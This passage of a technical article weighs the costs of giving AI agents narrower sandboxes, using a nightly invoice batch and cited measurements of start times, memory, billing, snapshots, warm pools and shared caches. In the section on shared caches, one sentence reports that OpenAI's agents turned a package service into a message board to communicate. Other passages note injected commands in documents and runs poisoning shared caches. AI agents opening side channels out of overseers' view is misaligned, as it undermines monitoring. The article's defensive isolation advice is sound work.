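| Per run | 1 | 6,010 s | 600,010 s |
| Per client within a run | 40 | 6,400 s | 600,400 s |
| Per item | 1,000 | 16,000 s | 610,000 s |

When invoices take little time to process, using one sandbox per client adds about 6% to the total, while using one per invoice makes the total about 2.7 times as large. When each invoice takes ten minutes, even one sandbox per invoice adds less than 2%.

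Preparing a separate sandbox for each invoice takes 10 seconds, which adds 167% to the 6 seconds of work on a short invoice and 1.7% to the 600 seconds on a long one. Putting several invoices in each sandbox divides this overhead by the number of invoices. To keep it below 10%, the firm would need more than 100 seconds of work per sandbox, or at least 17 short invoices.

Running sandboxes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce total sandbox time, which mostly determines the bill. If all 40 client sandboxes start together, the batch finishes in 160 seconds but uses 6,400 seconds of sandbox time. With 1,000 invoice sandboxes, the batch would finish in 16 seconds but use 16,000 seconds of sandbox time.

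Providers also limit how fast a customer can create sandboxes. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, allows five new sandboxes a second and 100 open at once on its Pro plan, according to its *Billing & limits* documentation. At that rate, processing 1,000 invoices for 16 seconds each, each in its own sandbox, would take about three and a half minutes, with 80 sandboxes open at a time. If each invoice took ten minutes, the limit of 100 open sandboxes would stretch the batch to about 100 minutes. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, instead raises the permitted rate gradually. A Pro account that has been idle can start about 75 sandboxes of the default size in the first minute.

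### What a quoted start time leaves out

Providers often quote start times of a second or less. Google Cloud, for example, says its Agent Engine Code Execution sandboxes can start and execute code in under a second. But those sandboxes have no network access, so an agent can't download missing packages, and the quoted time can't include that step.

Independent measurements of bare start times are in the same range. *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on an operating system for short cloud programs, reports a median first start of 1,055 milliseconds with Firecracker and 161 milliseconds with gVisor. The slowest 1% of gVisor starts took at least 1,185 milliseconds, so a batch of 1,000 would probably include about ten starts that slow.

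Preparing a container can take much longer than starting it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a container that needed three Python packages and whose image was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages and 2.1 seconds to start the container and load them.

They also ran 1,535 data-analysis scripts, each in a new gVisor sandbox, and compared several ways of supplying the packages. The averages below are their total times divided by the number of scripts. The scripts themselves took about 6 seconds each, so the results are easy to use in the formula.

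| How each sandbox gets its packages | Average time until ready | 1,000 sandboxes, 6 s of work each | Compared with one sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs them every time | 17.1 s | 23,100 s | 3.8 times |
| Loads them from one large shared image | 4.9 s | 10,900 s | 1.8 times |
| Starts from one of 33 shared snapshots | 0.8 s | 6,800 s | 1.1 times |

How a sandbox is prepared therefore matters as much as its scope. One sandbox per invoice would be very expensive for a firm that installs packages every time, but would cost a firm with good snapshots about 13% more than a single sandbox. Processing invoices may require fewer packages than data analysis, which would make all three figures smaller.

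Sivaraman and colleagues recorded the code an agent wrote for 1,084 tasks from three benchmarks, then replayed it both in each benchmark's sandbox and in their own. Their sandbox took less time to prepare, which made the short tasks in one benchmark 13 times faster overall but the longer tasks in the other two only 1.2 times faster. The replay left out the time the model took to write the code, so users would notice a smaller speedup.

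Preparation can still take up a large share of the time on long tasks, because larger projects often need more of it. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed a coding agent on 144 programming tasks that mostly took 5 to 11 minutes. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, even though the images were already on the machine. Most of that startup time went on adjusting file ownership in the images, which averaged 3.5 GB. By the formula, using a separate container for each task made the total time about 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as the work alone. The file ownership step arose in one container tool, Podman, on one machine, so other platforms could avoid much of the delay.

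Starting many sandboxes at once can slow each of them. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which describes a lighter alternative to containers for training coding agents, found that operating-system work took up much of the preparation time when many environments started in parallel. The formula assumes a fixed preparation time, so it would underestimate the total for an overloaded machine.

### Memory

Every open sandbox occupies memory, even when idle. Zheng and colleagues measured about 185 MB per sandbox before the agent had run a command, mostly for the agent's control program. Running a project's tests or installing packages raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and some tasks reached 4 GB.

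The peaks lasted only a second or two, which makes capacity hard to plan. If an operator reserves 2 to 4 GB per sandbox to cover them, a 128 GB machine can hold only 32 to 64 sandboxes, and most of its processor time goes unused. If the operator reserves less, a sandbox that reaches its limit may crash and lose its work. Zheng and colleagues propose a separate memory allowance for each command within one container. This avoids starting more containers, but the commands can still read each other's files.

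Simpler sandboxes need far fewer resources. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB of memory for each idle container and 200 MB at peak, so 512 containers, all sharing one 1.1 GB image, used only 5% of a large server's memory. An invoice reader that only extracts text and figures is probably closer to these containers than to a coding agent that runs a project's tests.

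Some arrangements pay for isolation with unused capacity instead, as Activepieces does with its one flow per worker.

### How providers bill idle time

An agent's sandbox is often idle while the model produces the next command. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* estimates that agents typically spend 30% to 70% of their time waiting for models, databases and other services. Providers charge for this time in different ways. The table gives list prices from their documentation for the sandbox sizes they use as defaults or examples.

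| Provider | Processor while waiting | Memory while waiting | Price of an idle hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (AgentCore microVM) | Free | Charged as used, with a minimum of 128 MB | At least $0.002 |
| Vercel (4 GB) | Free | Charged as allocated | About $0.085 |
| E2B (0.5 GiB) | Charged as allocated | Charged as allocated | About $0.109 |
| GitHub (Copilot cloud sandbox, 4 GiB) | Charged by time | Charged as allocated | About $0.13 |

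The sandboxes differ in size, so the last column can't be used to rank the providers. The AWS figure is a minimum that an agent will often exceed. In the current version of that service, AWS reclaims unused memory after two minutes, but the customer still pays for a large table that an agent keeps in memory. For the Instances version, AWS charges for a whole machine for as long as it runs. InfoQ cites a cost analysis that found microVMs can be cheaper for agents with long idle gaps.

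At E2B's rate, the nightly batch would cost about $0.18 with one sandbox, $0.19 with one per client and $0.48 with one per invoice, excluding model, storage and monthly fees. For this job, the narrowest scope would add about $0.30 a night compared with a single sandbox.

Minimum charges can widen the gap. Vercel charges for at least one minute of memory per sandbox, so a 16-second run is billed as 60 seconds. The memory for 1,000 invoice sandboxes of the default size would cost about $1.41, compared with $0.14 for one sandbox that handled the whole batch. The memory cost is ten times as high, although the total sandbox time is only 2.7 times as long. Vercel's fee for creating sandboxes, 60 cents per million, is negligible.

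### Forgetting to stop a sandbox

A sandbox can sit idle after its work for far longer than it took to prepare. LangChain's sample code for one sandbox per conversation sets an idle limit of one hour, so a one-minute run occupies the sandbox for 61 minutes if nothing stops it sooner. An hour may be reasonable for a conversation, since the user might come back, but a sandbox that processes a single invoice isn't needed once the invoice is finished.

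If the firm adapts that code to give each invoice its own sandbox but forgets to stop them, each sandbox lasts 3,616 seconds instead of 16. At the rates in LangChain's *Pricing*, 1,000 sandboxes with one virtual processor and 4 GiB of memory would then cost about $132 a night instead of $0.58, assuming idle time is billed at the same rate as working time. If the whole batch shared one sandbox, forgetting to stop it would add only about 13 cents. Narrow scope therefore makes reliable cleanup much more important.

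Forgotten sandboxes also count towards a plan's limit on how many can run at once. If that limit is 100, the batch would stop after 100 invoices until the oldest sandboxes timed out.

The simplest fix is to stop the sandbox as soon as the work ends. LangChain's basic examples put the stop command in a block of code that runs even if the agent fails. That block won't run if the machine executing it crashes, so the platform still needs an idle limit. With default settings, a sandbox left on after a one-minute run would last about 16 minutes in total on AgentCore and about 11 on Cloudflare, whose documentation gives a default idle limit of ten minutes. Vercel uses a five-minute timeout instead.

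Stopping a sandbox may not delete its files. LangChain typically deletes a stopped sandbox after 14 days unless the developer chooses another period. With one sandbox per invoice, the firm could accumulate 14,000 stopped sandboxes whose disks still hold its clients' documents. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely by default. It describes an optional deletion limit on one page of its documentation but says on another that no such option exists, so a customer should test the limit before relying on it.

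### Snapshots

A snapshot lets a platform prepare a sandbox once and start many others from the result. Sivaraman and colleagues save the memory of a sandbox that has already loaded a set of packages. For each script, their software estimates how long each snapshot would take to restore, adds the time to load any missing packages, and picks the snapshot with the lowest total.

A platform can't make a snapshot for every possible script. The researchers counted 1,308 different combinations of packages across the scripts in two of their test sets, and a snapshot for each would have needed 279 GB. Their 33 shared snapshots fitted within a 10 GB limit. A platform also can't always predict at the start what an agent will need. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. On scripts from a different source, the average preparation time rose from 0.8 to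 1.9 seconds, and the slowest 5% took at least 7 seconds.

The main isolation risk is that a snapshot copies whatever was in the original sandbox. When a developer captures a running sandbox, LangChain keeps its installed packages, home folders and temporary files by default. If someone had signed in to the accounting service there, every sandbox created from the snapshot would start with that login. LangChain can also save memory, including running processes and any secrets in them. The firm should build its snapshot from a clean image, before adding any credentials or client files.

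When a snapshot is taken matters for the same reason. TanStack can take one after setup, which is the default where the provider supports snapshots, or after a run. A snapshot taken after setup contains the packages and the code, while one taken after a run also contains whatever the run left behind. A later run that starts from a post-run snapshot therefore inherits those leftovers, even though its sandbox is new.

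Snapshots also go out of date. If the firm fixes a flaw in its PDF library on Tuesday but keeps using Monday's snapshot, every new sandbox will still have the flaw. TanStack lets developers set a maximum age, such as 24 hours, after which it rebuilds the sandbox. Vercel's snapshots expire by default 30 days after their last use. This saves storage, but a snapshot that the firm uses every night never expires, even if it is out of date.

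A developer can ask LangChain for the latest version of its standard snapshot or for a fixed version. The latest version may include security fixes but can change without the developer noticing. A fixed version gives repeatable results, but someone has to update it.

A snapshot can also change how a script behaves. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that some packages modify others when they load. A script that starts from a snapshot containing such a package will run with those modifications, even if it doesn't import the package. They recommend leaving such packages out of the snapshot and loading them only when a script needs them.

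### Warm pools

A warm pool shortens the wait for a sandbox by starting sandboxes before anyone needs them. In Red Hat's version of Agent Sandbox, a request gets a ready sandbox from the pool within milliseconds, and the pool starts a replacement. A cold start there takes seconds or minutes, depending on image size, download speed and whether a virtual machine has to start.

The pool has to cover the requests that arrive while replacements are starting:

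`pool size ≈ arrival rate × replacement time`

If ten requests arrive per second and a replacement takes three seconds, the pool needs about 30 idle sandboxes. At E2B's default rate, they would cost roughly $2,350 a month. If each replacement took 17.4 seconds, as in the test with the uncached image, the pool would need 174.

The formula uses averages, so 30 is a minimum. If requests arrive at random, more than 30 will often come within three seconds, and a pool of about 40 would be enough roughly 95% of the time. In a nightly batch, by contrast, all 1,000 invoices arrive together, so the firm could fill the pool just before two o'clock and leave it empty the rest of the day.

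A shared pool can't hold anything specific to one client, so the platform has to load each invoice and credential after it assigns the sandbox. The platform also has to replace the pool after a security update, since sandboxes that started earlier still have the old software.

A warm sandbox must be unused, because a script that cleans a used one removes only what its author thought of and may leave behind a background process or a changed start-up file.

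Some systems reuse warm containers to save time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, does this for short tasks such as compiling code in its infrastructure for training agents. The same system offers microVMs for work that needs stronger isolation between tenants. Reuse is easier to justify when all the tasks belong to one company, but anything left over from one task can still spoil the result of another. An operator who buys a service with "warm" sandboxes should ask whether anyone has used them before.

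### Pausing and resuming

Pausing suits conversations, where the user may return after ten minutes or two days. E2B saves the disk and the memory, so programs continue where they stopped. Pausing takes about four seconds per GiB of memory, which is about two seconds for E2B's default sandbox but would be about half a minute for one with 8 GiB. Resuming takes about one second. E2B doesn't charge for computing while a sandbox is paused.

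The sample code in *Temporal Sandbox Orchestration Harness* (Chavis and Richter, 2026) pauses a sandbox after 30 idle seconds, instead of the software's default of five minutes. Chavis and Richter work for Temporal, which makes software that keeps long-running jobs going through failures. The shorter limit saves money if users take long breaks, but a user who replies every 40 seconds would wait for the sandbox to resume each time.

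Pausing lowers the cost of a session's sandbox without narrowing its scope. Resuming the sandbox restores everything in it, including any hostile background process or secret in a program's memory. Programs usually have to reopen connections to outside services, and short-lived credentials may have expired.

Developers also can't rely completely on saved memory. If E2B repeatedly fails to save the memory during an automatic pause, it eventually saves only the disk, and the sandbox restarts when it resumes. E2B expects this to be very rare. An agent will lose less if it writes important results to files.

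### Read-only shared caches

Several sandboxes can share one copy of the files they all need, as long as none of them can change it. In Sivaraman and colleagues' system, all sandboxes use the same read-only set of system files and packages. When a program changes one of these files, its sandbox keeps the changed version in its own memory, and the others still use the original.

Sharing saves storage and start-up time. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate computers, compares two ways of launching the same kind of environment.

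| Configuration | Launch time | Storage for each environment |
|---|---|---|
| A new Docker environment | 12.3 s | 6.6 GiB |
| Copies that share unchanged data | 1.7 s | 12.5 MiB |

For 1,000 environments, the first would need about 6.5 TiB and the second about 12 GiB, plus the shared original.

One bad file can reach every sandbox that reads the cache, so someone has to check what goes in. Many caches save whatever a program requests for the first time. If the agents' own runs can trigger this, a run may be able to influence what later runs receive. Agents can also use such a service to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a package service into a message board. The firm could instead have a separate process fill the cache with approved versions on a schedule and give the sandboxes read-only access. A package outside the approved set would then take longer to obtain or need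 a person's permission.

### Lost working state

The formula assumes that an invoice takes the same amount of work in every scope, but an agent often learns something from one item that helps with the next. Suppose the 1,000 invoices come from 100 suppliers, and the agent needs 20 extra seconds to write a script for each supplier's layout. In one sandbox it writes 100 scripts, and the total rises from 6,010 to 8,010 seconds. With one sandbox per invoice it writes 1,000 scripts, and the total rises from 16,000 to 36,000 seconds. The narrow scope now takes 4.5 times as long as the single sandbox, up from 2.7 times, and the firm also pays for more use of the model.

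An approved script in a read-only folder would recover most of that time. Gumloop's persistent folders serve a similar purpose.

Developers also have to write code to move files in and out of the sandbox. In LangChain's guide, the application uploads documents, scripts and memories before the agent starts, and downloads the results afterwards. If the download fails but the cleanup succeeds, the results are lost.

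### Debugging and recovery

Deleting a sandbox also deletes the evidence of what went wrong in it. Running the job again may not reproduce the fault, because agents don't always take the same steps. Zheng and colleagues ran one programming task three times with the same agent. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

The platform should therefore save the commands, their output and the software versions before it deletes anything. It could also pause a failed sandbox so a person can inspect it. That sandbox may contain a client's documents and possibly a working credential, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

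Recovery takes extra work when the conversation and the sandbox are in different places. Chavis and Richter describe a failure in which the conversation survives but the sandbox is lost, so the platform has to create another sandbox and restore its files. If it restores only the conversation, the model may try to open a spreadsheet it created earlier that no longer exists. They report that teams building coding agents all write similar software for starting sandboxes, saving their state, recovering from failures and cleaning up. This software may well cost a small firm more than the sandboxes.

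Narrower scope also reduces the time lost to some failures. If each invoice has its own sandbox and one crashes, the firm loses at most 16 seconds of sandbox time. If the whole batch shares one sandbox and it crashes near the end with nothing saved elsewhere, the firm loses more than an hour and a half.

### Measured overhead: IsolateGPT and Airlock

*IsolateGPT* (2024) gives an early measurement of the overhead of isolating an agent's apps. Its system runs each app in a separate environment with its own language model and memory. A central program passes requests between the apps and asks the user for permission when one app needs help from another. The paper compares this system with a version that has the same features but runs all the apps together.

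Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of the queries, and the overhead grew with the number of apps a query needed. The system was an unoptimised prototype using GPT-4, so the figure is a rough guide to the design's overhead and not a prediction for current products. The versions with and without isolation were equally accurate on tasks with one app, several apps or apps working together.

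Users of the isolated version had more to do, however. In one example, a user gave a medical app personal details and then asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the assistant passed on everything, including the user's history of heart surgery. With isolation, the user refused to share the details, and the travel app asked for the information it needed. The paper treats this extra effort as necessary for privacy.

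*Airlock* (2026) reports the delay added by a system that confines and supervises OpenClaw agents. The average task time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds (7%), and the time spent outside the model rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds (33%). Both increases reflect the same delay of about five seconds, but the first percentage is smaller because the model accounts for most of the task time. Commands that mainly used the network took 39% longer, while those that mainly used the disk took no longer than before. These figures exclude any delay from keeping an optional record of the agent's actions.

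Such a delay would have a larger effect on an agent that spends more of its time running programs. In the coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues timed, work outside the model took 55% to 60% of the total time. If that work took 33% longer, the whole task would take about 18% to 20% longer.

IsolateGPT separates apps, and Airlock adds controls around an agent. Neither measures the effect of moving from one sandbox per run to one per item, so a firm considering this move should time its own work and put the results into the formula.

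### The case for a wider scope

Many agents do work that depends on what they did before. A developer may spend three days with an agent on one program, with the code, test database and running server all in the same sandbox. Creating a new sandbox for each message would repeat the setup dozens of times and lose the state that the next message depends on. AWS offers its longer shared sessions for this kind of work. IT Brief New Zealand lists software development, security reviews and operating desktop programs as work that needs continuity for hours or days.

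Several people may also want the same sandbox. Suppose two bookkeepers prepare one client's annual accounts together and have the same access rights, so neither would learn anything forbidden by seeing the other's draft. With separate sandboxes, they would have to copy files back and forth, and either might continue from an old version, a mistake that a shared sandbox could prevent.

Some agents gain little from separate environments. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of agents' use of computing resources, describes systems in which one container handles searches for many requests at once, while coding agents commonly get a container each. A shared search tool leaves much less for other requests to find, but only if it stores nothing between requests, including queries, and can't run arbitrary code or commands.

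Trust between users is not enough to justify sharing, because an injected command in an invoice that one bookkeeper opens could change the other's files. Users can also mislead each other by accident, as with the two meanings of "last year". The case for sharing is strongest when users have the same rights, work on the same material and rarely bring in documents from outsiders.

LangChain also warns that a sandbox shared by all of an assistant's conversations accumulates files and memory use over time, and suggests resetting it periodically from a snapshot. A weekly reset would let the bookkeepers continue from where they left off during the week and would limit how long a bad package or forgotten login could stay there. They would have to save the final accounts and anything else they wanted to keep outside the sandbox before each reset.
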